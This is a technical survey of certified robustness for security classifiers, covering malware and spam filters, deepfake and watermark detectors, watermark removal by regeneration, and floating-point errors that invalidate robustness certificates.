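Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, propose certifying a program's extracted features instead of its bytes. They target malware that rewrites its own instructions while keeping its behaviour, which can change many bytes at once. Their detector groups the 2,381 EMBER features into blocks of about 50 and makes 50 copies of them. In each copy it sets a random fifth of the blocks to zero and adds noise to some of the remaining features, then it classifies the copies and takes a vote. They report that it resists such rewriting better than the same kind of classifier without this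 smoothing.

A radius measured in features is useful only if the attacker can't easily change many features. That is doubtful for EMBER's histograms, because adding a single section to a file can shift all of their values.

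## Spam filters and text classifiers

Spammers can change a message more freely than malware authors can change a program, because the program has to keep working and the message only has to stay persuasive. They can add or replace words, or rewrite the whole message. Researchers have certified text classifiers against added words, replaced words and small numbers of edits, but not against rewriting.

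### The good word attack

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. They attacked naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters that they had trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters give each word a weight, positive if it suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail, and block a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can get a message under the threshold by adding enough words with negative weights, without removing anything.

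The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the attacker learned from the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 words | 149 words |
| Its verdicts on 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Its verdicts on 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it relied on more extreme weights, so an attacker who could find the words with the most negative weights needed very few of them to evade it. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because a lot of spam already contained them.

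The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Their attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters caught by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on some of the altered messages, the filters caught about as much of the altered spam as they had originally caught of ordinary spam. However, the simulated spammers kept using the same word lists after the retraining, which an adaptive adversary would not do. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

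### The price of ignoring good words

A monotone filter avoids this race. Fleshman and colleagues applied the non-negative constraint from their malware work to spam. No word could have a negative weight, so by the monotonicity proof, no added word could lower a message's score. They used two public email collections from TREC, a series of text-retrieval evaluations. The 2006 collection has about 38,000 messages and the 2007 collection has about 75,000. Roughly two-thirds of each is spam. The filters checked for the 10,000 most common words, and the attacker had white-box access.

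| Collection and filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Precision | Added words needed to evade every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 7 |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | impossible |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | impossible |

If the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the non-negative filter blocked roughly 15% of legitimate messages in the 2006 data and 7% in the 2007 data, which few people would accept. These rates are probably so high because much of the evidence in email, such as the vocabulary of someone's work, suggests that a message is legitimate, and a non-negative filter cannot use that evidence.

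Fleshman and colleagues note that an earlier defence did worse on the 2006 data, catching 74.3% of spam under a weaker version of the attack. Their threat model excludes attacks that remove words and "wholly changed and newly crafted spam messages". Their argument for forcing attackers to use harder methods seems weaker for spam than for malware, since rewording an email takes minutes and can't break it.

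### Properties that hold for every input

Filters can also use facts about the sender. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues built classifiers to detect Twitter spam accounts and the links they post.

An ordinary certificate covers the surroundings of one input, so a high certified accuracy on test data says little about new kinds of spam. Chen and colleagues instead prove global properties, which hold for every possible input. They write F(x) for the score of an account x, and the classifier flags the account if F(x) is zero or more. They define five main properties:

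- **Monotonicity.** Raising a chosen feature while the others stay fixed never lowers the score. For some features the direction is reversed.
- **Stability.** Changing one chosen feature to any value at all moves the score by at most a constant c.
- **High confidence.** If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing any one low-cost feature cannot clear it.
- **Redundancy.** The designer sorts low-cost features into groups. If the classifier is at least 98% confident, an attacker must change features in two different groups to clear the account.
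- **Small neighbourhood.** If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c × ε.

A low-cost feature is one that an attacker can change with trivial time, effort and money. Chen and colleagues classed eight of the 15 account features as low-cost, including the length of the profile description, the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links. They based some of their other choices on prices from 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those advertised with longer names, and prices rose with the number of followers. They therefore required that more followers never make an account look more suspicious. A spammer can still pay for more followers to make an account look less suspicious.

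The classifier is a list of rules, such as "if the account has fewer than 500 followers and more than half its tweets contain links, add 1.2 to the score". Its output depends only on which thresholds an account crosses, so a finite set of yes-or-no variables can represent every possible account. A solver then searches for a pair of accounts that violates a property, and the property is proved if no such pair exists.

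If the solver finds a violation, the training program adds a constraint to rule it out. For example, if an account with 600 followers scores 0.9 and an otherwise identical one with 400 scores 0.5, the program requires that the first score not exceed the second. It then adjusts the rules to fit the data as well as possible under all the constraints so far and calls the solver again. Once no violations remain, it adds more rules to improve accuracy and repeats the process. The program may fail to find a classifier that satisfies every constraint, though it succeeded in all the reported experiments. The median training time was 29 hours for accounts and three days for links, compared with one minute for ordinary decision trees.

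| Property enforced | Spam accounts caught | False alarms | Spam links caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary trees) | 87.0% | 2.3% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.8% |
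| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% | not tested | not tested |

These losses are much smaller than those of the non-negative filters on the TREC data. The high-confidence property also lets a classifier keep using features that are cheap for attackers to change. A link classifier with the property caught 97.6% of spam links, while one restricted to expensive features caught only 79.9%. However, the classifier with the property raised more than three times as many false alarms as ordinary trees.

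Some of the guarantees are weak, however. For stability, Chen and colleagues set c to 8, so one easy change can lower an account's score from 3.9 to −4.1. With the usual sigmoid conversion, that cuts the confidence that the account is spam from 98% to less than 2%. The high-confidence property rules this out, but only for a single change, and redundancy doesn't prevent evasion by someone who changes easily changed features in two groups. A spammer could do this by altering both the profile description and the number of tweets.

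### Making evasion expensive

An earlier project accounts for cost but doesn't prove anything about all inputs. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that a standard distance such as L∞ treats every feature as equally easy to increase or decrease. For example, a spammer can register new domain names cheaply, but renting servers from hosts that ignore complaints costs more. They rated the cost of increasing and decreasing each of the 25 features of a Twitter link separately, using four categories from negligible to high.

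These categories define a box around each training example, wide for features an attacker can easily change and narrow for features that are hard to change. A decision tree divides examples by comparing a feature with a threshold. For each possible threshold, the training algorithm finds the examples an attacker could push across it without leaving their boxes. It then picks the threshold that best separates spam from legitimate links under roughly the worst combination of those changes.

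Chen and colleagues tested the result with a white-box attack that computes the lowest-cost evasion for a given link. The average cost was 10.6 times as high for their best model as for an ordinary one, while accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.5% and false alarms rose from 0.9% to 4.1%. The absolute cost was still low. Features ranged from 0 to 1, and the average cost was equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by about 0.11.

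This is strong evidence for each tested link, because the solver shows that no cheaper evasion exists under the assumed costs. Unlike the 2021 properties, it doesn't cover other links. Both projects also depend on their authors' judgement of what is cheap, and a feature that is expensive to fake today may become cheap once someone sells a service for it.

### Certificates for replaced words

For the text itself, the earliest certificates cover replaced words. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word xᵢ in a text a set S(x, i) of permitted substitutes, including the word itself. The certified set contains every text x′ in which

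x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i.

The attacker may replace every word at once. Each word has up to eight similar substitutes, and a language model screens out those that would make the text much less natural. Even so, a typical film review in the data has about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to check individually.

Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. If the permitted words at some position are (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5), the first number lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. These intervals pass through the network in the same way as intervals of pixel values. They also include combinations that match none of the permitted words, such as (0.9, 0.5), which makes the bounds looser. Training reduces this problem by adjusting the word representations so that the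 intervals fit tightly around the permitted substitutes.

The resulting network classified 75% of film reviews correctly when an attacker searched for the most damaging permitted word substitutions, compared with 8% for an ordinary network and 35% for one trained on extra examples with replaced words. Because these figures come from attacks, they don't measure the share of reviews that had a certificate.

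*SAFER* (2020) applies randomized smoothing to the same problem, replacing words with random synonyms instead of adding noise. The certificate relies on a word and its substitute having many synonyms in common. If they share 95%, one replacement can affect at most 5% of the votes, and ten can affect at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A unanimous verdict would therefore survive ten such replacements.

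Neither method covers the good word attack. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) notes that inserting a single word takes a text outside every certificate of this kind.

### Certificates for edited text

CERT-ED extends RS-Del, the same group's malware detector, from bytes to words and from two classes to any number of classes. Its certified radius is therefore measured in words inserted, deleted or replaced.

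CERT-ED classifies many copies of a message, each with words randomly deleted, and takes a majority vote. On SpamAssassin, a public email collection with an average message length of 228 words, it was 97.8% accurate with 90% of the words deleted, compared with 98.0% for the same network without smoothing. The median certified radius was six words, the largest possible at this deletion rate. If a spammer adds seven words, all seven are deleted from only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the copies, so the spammer can influence more than half the votes. Deleting 95% of the words would raise the limit to 13.

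Good word attacks can easily exceed these limits. Certifying robustness to the 112 words added in Lowd and Meek's attack without feedback would require a deletion rate of about 99.4%, which leaves one or two words of an average message. The comparison is rough because their filters were much simpler than the network behind CERT-ED, and 112 words might not fool it.

Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 1,000 messages. The attacker could see the filter's confidence after each attempt.

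| Attack | Main kind of change | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | inserted and replaced words | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| BAE-I | inserted words | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| BERT-Attack | replaced words | 54.6% | 94.7% |
| TextFooler | replaced words | 36.2% | 95.5% |
| DeepWordBug | altered spelling | 80.2% | 94.3% |

CERT-ED helped a lot against attacks that replace words but hardly at all against BAE-I, which barely affected the ordinary network. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. This may make smoothed filters look more robust than they are, because they take longer to answer each query. On a collection of satirical and genuine news, every Clare attack on CERT-ED timed out.

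*Text-CRS* (2023) claims broader coverage than SAFER, which certifies only word replacements. It has separate certificates for replaced, reordered, inserted and deleted words, and its most general version had an average certified accuracy of 78.1% across the attacks it was tested on. Huang and colleagues argue, however, that Text-CRS cannot guarantee its classification against even one arbitrary edit if a text is longer than two words. The two claims seem compatible, because Text-CRS measures changes partly by how far they move the words' numerical representations, so its certificates may cover some insertions but not all.

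As with images, a certificate can also cover inputs that should get a different verdict. Adding "not" to a film review may reverse its meaning, yet a certificate with a radius of one word guarantees that the verdict stays the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it less serious for tasks such as detecting fake news, where the verdict depends on more of the text.

### Why a paraphrase is not covered

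A spammer could replace "holiday" with "vacation" in the sentence "You have won a free holiday, so claim it today." A substitution certificate covers this change if "vacation" is on the list of allowed substitutes for "holiday", and an edit-distance certificate covers it if the radius is at least one word edit.

The spammer could also write "A trip at no cost is waiting for your reply." This makes much the same offer in the same number of words, but it is outside both certified sets. A substitution certificate would have to allow "trip" to replace "have" and "at" to replace "won". Every word has changed, so the edit distance is ten, which exceeds the maximum of six for a whole message at CERT-ED's 90% deletion rate. Rewording a full email would usually take far more edits.

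The filter may well recognise a paraphrased spam message as spam, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it labels the message "legitimate", it may also issue a spoofed certificate, because CERT-ED certifies "legitimate" and "spam" verdicts in the same way.

Researchers have long known about this gap. Jia and colleagues list paraphrasing separately from word substitution, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) also treats sentence-level changes as a separate category. Huang and colleagues note that attackers typically use language models to paraphrase whole sentences, but none of the five attacks in their paper does so.

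As of 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a certified spam filter against messages rewritten by a language model. Such a test would show how well the filter detects spam that its certificates don't cover. No one appears to have published a bypass of a certified spam filter in everyday use either, but the lack of published bypasses is little reason for confidence, because there is no public sign that any email provider uses such a filter.

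## Deepfake and watermark detectors

Someone who spreads a fake picture or video needs it to look real, so small changes to pixel values are a natural way to evade detectors of AI-generated images. Certificates based on pixel distance therefore seem to suit these detectors better than distance-based certificates suit spam filters, since a spammer can reword a message freely.

There are two ways to detect AI-generated images. A trace detector is a classifier trained to recognise flaws left by the generation process, such as odd textures or unnatural blinking. A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that the generator's operator put into the picture. Researchers have certified watermark detectors against small pixel changes, but nobody appears to have published a certified trace detector. The attacks on trace detectors described below therefore did not disprove any certified guarantee.

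### Attacks on trace detectors

In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2021), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues attacked three deepfake video detectors. Two of them, XceptionNet and MesoNet, classify each frame separately, and the third classifies seven frames at a time. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the black-box attacks, the attacker knew how the detector located faces but could otherwise only submit frames and see the probabilities it gave for "real" and "fake".

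The table shows how often the detectors classified altered fakes as real, first for uncompressed video and then for compressed video.

| Attack | XceptionNet | MesoNet | Seven-frame detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 99.9% / 58.5% | 98.2% / 92.7% | 100% / 77.7% |
| White-box, designed to survive compression | 99.9% / 98.2% | 99.7% / 99.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Black-box | 94.7% / 63.7% | 85.9% / 78.2% | 88.0% / 24.4% |
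| Black-box, designed to survive compression | 96.2% / 83.9% | 86.4% / 78.3% | 88.2% / 51.0% |

Compression matters because social media sites compress the videos that people upload. It made many of the simpler attacks fail, but in the white-box setting, attacks designed to withstand compression worked almost as well as on uncompressed video. The university's announcement, UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*, gives a lower white-box success rate of 84.96% for compressed video, which comes from an extra test on XceptionNet with smaller changes.

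The black-box attacks were less practical than their success rates suggest. The version designed to survive compression needed 2,153 queries per frame on average, or nearly four million for a minute of video at 30 frames per second. A detection service could notice or refuse that many queries. Hussain and colleagues withheld their code and called for "provably robust" detectors.

Newer trace detectors are still vulnerable. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attacked two image detectors without access to their parameters and got 99.6% and 98.8% of about 1,400 deepfakes classified as real. The changes were often visible, though. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, the altered pictures averaged 69, compared with 91 for an older attack that succeeded about 72% of the time. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) is somewhat more encouraging.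 It found that a simple defence made four detectors significantly more robust to the strongest of five black-box attacks.

Trace detectors also fail without an attacker when the generator is unfamiliar. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), one detector recognised only 51 of 1,000 fake images that differed from its training data. Several others fell to 0% accuracy after imperceptible changes to the images. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tested existing detectors on images from six generators that were new to them. When thresholds were set to let at most 1% of generated images pass as real, the detectors classified almost no real images as real.

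Both papers propose approving real images instead of catching fake ones. Their detector checks how well each of several known generators can reconstruct a picture. It approves the picture only if the resulting score passes a threshold for every generator, and otherwise it abstains. The 2026 paper sets these thresholds to meet the same 1% limit and reports that the detector can still recognise real images. An attacker has to pass all the thresholds at once, which is harder than crossing a single boundary, and in tests the method resisted attacks much better than ordinary detectors. The paper calls an approval a certification, but it isn't a proof, because the 1% limit applies to unaltered generated images and the evidence about altered ones comes from attacks of a stated size.

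### Why trace detectors are hard to certify

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, so a designer could apply it to a trace detector, but the detector would likely lose accuracy. The traces are often faint, and *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes that ordinary resizing and compression destroy them. The noise that smoothing adds would probably hide many of them too.

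Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a limit of this kind. They consider a detector that converts each picture into an internal list of numbers. Suppose that adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to this list changes the verdict with probability at most α. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between real and fake pictures, which is the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other, measured on the same internal numbers. Then

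AUC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2)/(1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²)/(2(1 − α)), where ψ = 2Φ(W/2σ) − 1.

With α = 1%, the AUC (where 50% is guessing) is at most 97% if W is twice σ, 83% if W equals σ, and 69% if W is half σ. The AUC is limited because the noise clouds around real and fake pictures overlap, so a detector that gives the same verdict throughout each cloud must misclassify some pictures in the overlap.

Saberi and colleagues also trained face-forgery detectors with increasing amounts of noise and found that the AUC fell as robustness rose. The theorem doesn't rule out a certified trace detector, because it allows a detector to be both accurate and robust when real and fake pictures are far apart. But better generators bring them closer together, so a detector that achieves both today may not continue to do so.

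### Certified speaker recognition

The nearest certified system for audio identifies speakers and makes no attempt to detect fakes. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, started from models that convert a recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers, and pick the enrolled speaker with the nearest stored voiceprint. Their certified version averages the voiceprints of many noisy copies of the recording. If g is this average, c₁ the nearest stored voiceprint and c₂ the second nearest, the certified L2 radius is

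R = σΦ⁻¹(φ), where φ = ½ + g·(c₁ − c₂)/(2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

When g is equally close to both speakers, φ is ½ and the radius is zero. The radius grows as g moves away from the second speaker and towards the first.

At the default noise level of 0.01, the certified radii were only a few thousandths. A three-second clip in these tests has 48,000 samples. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, changing every sample by the smallest step of 16-bit audio is a distance of about 0.0067, more than many of these certificates cover. The smoothed model withstood much larger changes in actual attacks, though Korzh and colleagues caution that stronger attacks exist. Computing a certificate took about 30 seconds with one model and 120 with the other.

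The method also applies only to identification, where the system picks one of several enrolled speakers. It cannot certify verification, where the system checks whether two recordings come from the same person, because the formula needs a second-nearest speaker.

Korzh and colleagues state that current methods cannot certify these models against deepfakes. A certificate covers only small additions to one particular recording. It doesn't carry over even to another genuine recording of the same speaker, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice, which is also a new recording. If the model identifies the clone as the victim, the method may also certify that answer, which would be a spoofed certificate.

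### A certificate for image watermarks

A typical image watermark is a string of bits that an encoder hides in the picture and a decoder later tries to read. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used 30 bits and counted a picture as watermarked if at least 25 of the decoded bits matched the watermark. Random bits match that well only about once in 6,000 tries.

An attacker may remove a watermark so that an AI-generated picture passes as real, or forge one so that a real picture looks AI-generated. Jiang and colleagues certify robustness against both attacks. They assume that the attacker knows everything, including the hidden string and the parameters of the encoder and decoder, but can only change the picture by an L2 distance of less than R.

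Their best method makes many noisy copies of a picture, counts the matching bits in each and takes the median. Suppose σ = 0.1 and 10% of the copies of a watermarked picture match in fewer than 25 places. By the argument behind randomized smoothing, a change of length d can raise that share to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) + d/σ).

For d = 0.1, this is 39%, so more than half of the copies still match in at least 25 places. The median is therefore at least 25, and the detector finds the watermark. For d = 0.2, the share could reach 76%, so there is no certificate. The proof against forgery uses the same argument to limit how far the median can rise.

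This certificate has an advantage over those for ordinary image classifiers because the company that generates a picture can compute the certificate before releasing the picture, when the company knows that it is watermarked and unaltered. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert can spoof certificates only when the defender sees just the altered picture.

The certified set is small, however. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. At σ = 0.1, this limits the radius to about 0.32 even if every copy matches. Brightening one of their 128 by 128 pixel pictures by a single step moves it a distance of 0.87, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is already outside that radius. More noise could extend the radius, but too much makes the decoder misread the bits.

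A certificate against watermark removal can have a radius of at most Δ, the distance between the original image and its watermarked version, because the detector should report no watermark in the original. No better method can remove this limit. If the original also has a certificate against forgery, the two radii can add up to at most Δ. An invisible watermark makes Δ small, so its certified radius must be small too.

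Jiang and colleagues also tested four kinds of attack, including a white-box attack adapted to the smoothing. As JPEG compression increased, the ordinary decoder eventually missed 25% of the watermarks, while the smoothed one still missed almost none. Against the white-box attacks, both decoders missed few watermarks when the changes were small, and the smoothed one missed fewer when they were larger. The black-box attack eventually made both decoders miss every watermark, but it needed larger changes against the smoothed one.

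A later method, W-CR, from *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026), certifies against a wider set of changes, to the positions of pixels as well as their values, somewhat like the rotation certificates for image classifiers.

### Regenerated images

A generative model can redraw a picture so that the scene looks the same but the fine detail is new. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies how this affects watermarks. The attacker has only the watermarked picture and doesn't know how the watermark works.

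In a test of four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, regeneration removed three of them (DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL) more than 99% of the time. The fourth, StegaStamp, resisted until the regeneration was strong enough to noticeably lower image quality.

They also proved that this must happen to any faint watermark. Regeneration involves random noise of some strength σ. Let Δ again be the L2 size of the watermark, and let L measure how much the model's internal representation magnifies it (L = 1 if the model works directly on pixels). If a detector raises false alarms on a share a of regenerated pictures that never had a watermark, it must miss at least a share

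Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − LΔ/σ)

of the regenerated pictures that did. When LΔ = σ and the false alarm rate is 1%, the detector misses at least 91%.

This has the same form as the bound in randomized smoothing, except that the attacker, rather than the defender, adds the noise, to hide the difference the watermark made.

The theorem is consistent with the certificate of Jiang and colleagues, because regenerated pictures usually lie far outside the certified set. Zhao and colleagues report removing 98% of RivaGAN watermarks while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of similarity to the original, above 30 decibels. For a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, a PSNR of 30 is a distance of 7.0, more than twenty times the largest certified radius of 0.32. Even an ideal certificate would not reach that distance, because no certificate against removal can exceed the size of the watermark,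 and the three watermarks that failed have a PSNR of roughly 40, which is a distance of about 2.2 for a picture of that size.

Later attacks extended to watermarks that Zhao and colleagues had considered promising. One of these, Tree-Ring, had resisted regeneration in their tests. It is a semantic watermark, meaning that it alters the content or layout of the generated picture instead of adding a faint pattern to a finished one. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) attacks such watermarks by altering the picture's frequencies, without feedback from the detector or knowledge of the scheme. According to University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the method worked more than half the time, including on Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. The abstract of *UnMarker* concludes that watermarking is "not a viable defense against deepfakes". That seems too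 strong for a method with this success rate, since a watermark is still useful if it survives some attacks or if nobody attacks it.

Attackers may not need a specialised tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested ordinary image-editing models on Tree-Ring. GPT-4o left the watermark detectable in 56% of pictures, fewer than UnMarker did without cropping. With cropping, UnMarker left it detectable in only 18%.

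None of these removal studies appears to have tested a certified watermark, and Jiang and colleagues did not test regeneration. There is little doubt that regeneration would remove a faint certified watermark, because Zhao and colleagues' theorem applies to every possible detector, including a smoothed one. A test would mainly show how much picture quality an attacker would have to sacrifice.

### A lower bound on detection error

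Saberi and colleagues proved a related theorem about watermarks at about the same time. It concerns a whole collection of pictures with the same secret key. Let e₀ be the share of watermarked pictures that the detector misses and e₁ the share of unwatermarked ones that it wrongly flags, both after regeneration. Then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ 2Φ(−d/2),

where d is the Wasserstein distance between watermarked and unwatermarked pictures, divided by the strength of the noise relative to the picture. A detector that ignores the picture and guesses has errors that add up to 100%. The theorem puts the sum at 80% or more for d = 0.5, 62% for d = 1, 32% for d = 2 and only 5% for d = 4.

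The proof assumes Gaussian noise and measures distance in L2. It holds for every detector and every method of cleaning up the noisy image. It does not guarantee that the cleaned image looks good, which depends on the cleaning model. In experiments on 100 ImageNet images, the detection AUC for three faint watermarks fell below 65%, with little visible damage to the images.

The theorem doesn't show that strong watermarks must fail, because its bound approaches zero as d grows. Tree-Ring changes pictures so much that the bound is useless, and regeneration had little effect on it. But a different attack, which changed no pixel value by more than two brightness steps, reduced Tree-Ring's AUC to 14%, far worse than guessing. The same attack reduced StegaStamp to the level of guessing only with changes of about 12 steps, which can be visible. Saberi and colleagues also forged watermarks on real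 pictures. They conclude that designing a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

The theorem also does not rule out a detector that flags every regenerated picture as suspicious. The error rate e₁ counts false alarms among genuine pictures that have been through regeneration, so this detector's e₁ would be 100%, which satisfies the theorem. Most genuine photographs have not been regenerated, so the detector might still rarely raise a false alarm on them. The proof by Zhao and colleagues has the same gap.

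### What defenders can still do

*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five public removal attacks and argues that an attacker who removes a watermark may still leave forensic traces of the removal. Checking for these traces makes the attack harder, but an adaptive adversary can fool trace detectors with further small changes. A detector that flags all regeneration would also flag real photographs that people have sharpened or enlarged with generative models.

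A stronger watermark is another option, but it lowers image quality. StegaStamp was the most robust of the four watermarks that Zhao and colleagues tested, but its pictures were noticeably blurred and had a PSNR of about 28.5, compared with 39 to 42 for the others. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) responds to UnMarker with an uncertified defence that combines two watermarks, one in the picture's fine detail and one in its broad, smooth structure. UnMarker uses different changes against each type, so an attacker would have to defeat both without ruining the picture.

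Loss of quality limits attackers, but how much depends on their purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that one kind of regeneration blurred images even though they scored well on the standard quality measures. Someone selling counterfeit artwork might find that blur unacceptable, but it may hardly matter in a fake news photograph that most people will see on a phone.

Signed provenance records avoid the problem of pixel distance. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a digitally signed record of the picture's origin. Any change to the signed content, however small, invalidates the signature, and forging a new one requires the signer's secret key. But an attacker can delete the record, and a picture without one may be genuine. The signature also proves only who signed the record, not that its contents are true.

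Watermarks can partly make up for this because they stay in the picture when someone strips the record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) finds that watermarks generally survive normal editing and recompression, but that a picture may have a valid signed record that points to one origin and a watermark that points to another. Checking both at least exposes the conflict, which checking only the signature would miss.

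A publisher can also keep its own registry. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* describes a database of perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A user submits a picture and gets back the most similar entries and their sources. If no entry is close enough, the system uses an ordinary trace detector instead.

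## Certificates that fail inside their own bounds

Most of the attacks described so far used inputs outside the certified set, so they did not contradict the proofs. The padding flaw in the non-negative MalConv was an exception, because the program did not satisfy an assumption of its proof. Almost every certificate has a similar weakness, because its proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round their results.

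### Why a proof can fail on a computer

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, as a limited count of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. It computes 1,000 + 1 as 1,000, because 1,001 needs four digits, so it computes 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 as 0. It computes 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 as 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same example for real computers. 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the common 32-bit floating-point format and 1 in the 64-bit format. In exact arithmetic, neither the format nor the order of addition would affect the result. A neural network adds thousands of products, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

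Rounding affects both the detector's scores and the calculation of the certificate. If the computed radius is slightly larger than the true one, the certificate is false for inputs between the two radii.

A verifier is a program that computes certificates for neural networks, and it is sound if it never issues a false certificate. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which introduced the verifier MIPVerify, defines a complete verifier as one that can settle every case given enough time. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify even borderline inputs, where a tiny error can change the answer.

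### False certificates for ordinary classifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, which turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. They used 32 MNIST digits and 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, adjusting the brightness of each to bring it close to the limit of what MIPVerify would certify. They ran the networks with five standard implementations of the same type of layer, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of these cases, they found a misclassified image within the supposedly certified bounds.

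The number of failures depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, a fast implementation with relatively large rounding errors failed for 25 of the 32 pictures, and the most reliable one failed for six.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses looser bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones, so the looser bounds prevented false certificates on those images. They obtained false certificates from CROWN only for a network they had built for that purpose.

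In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found misclassified versions of unaltered MNIST test images within the certified L2 radius. The table gives the share of images for which they reported one.

| Certificate | Classifier | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance formula | 45 linear classifiers, one per pair of digits | up to 23.24% |
| β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN | very small network | 2.6% |
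| Optimisation solver | network with 100 hidden units | 15.83% |
| Smoothing, 100 copies | network with 100 hidden units | up to 21.11% |
| Smoothing, 10,000 copies | network with 100 hidden units | up to 4.79% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. Jin and colleagues measured the length of each change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, so a change slightly longer than the radius could count as inside it. In one example, the measured length was 333.6087764918924 and the radius was 333.6087764918925. When they repeated the test on linear classifiers with a strict upper bound on the length, the highest failure rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers had no failures. They did not repeat the test with this bound on the neural networks.

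Sampling error is a further problem with the smoothing results. Jin and colleagues tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a failure if any received a different verdict. Near the edge of the certified radius, the true vote can be almost tied, so a vote over 100 copies will sometimes go the wrong way even if the certificate is correct. The much lower failure rates with 10,000 copies suggest that sampling caused many of the failures. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how sampling error and their attack interact.

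### Networks designed to pass verification

An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage than one who only submits inputs. A company might, for example, use a verifier to decide whether to trust a network from an outside developer.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) hid harmful behaviour in a network by exploiting numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. Szász and colleagues later repeated this attack on eight verifier set-ups, using 100 MNIST images. Three set-ups (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) failed to detect the hidden behaviour reliably. The other five detected it, and Szász and colleagues explain that the attack works only on verifiers that rely on optimisation.

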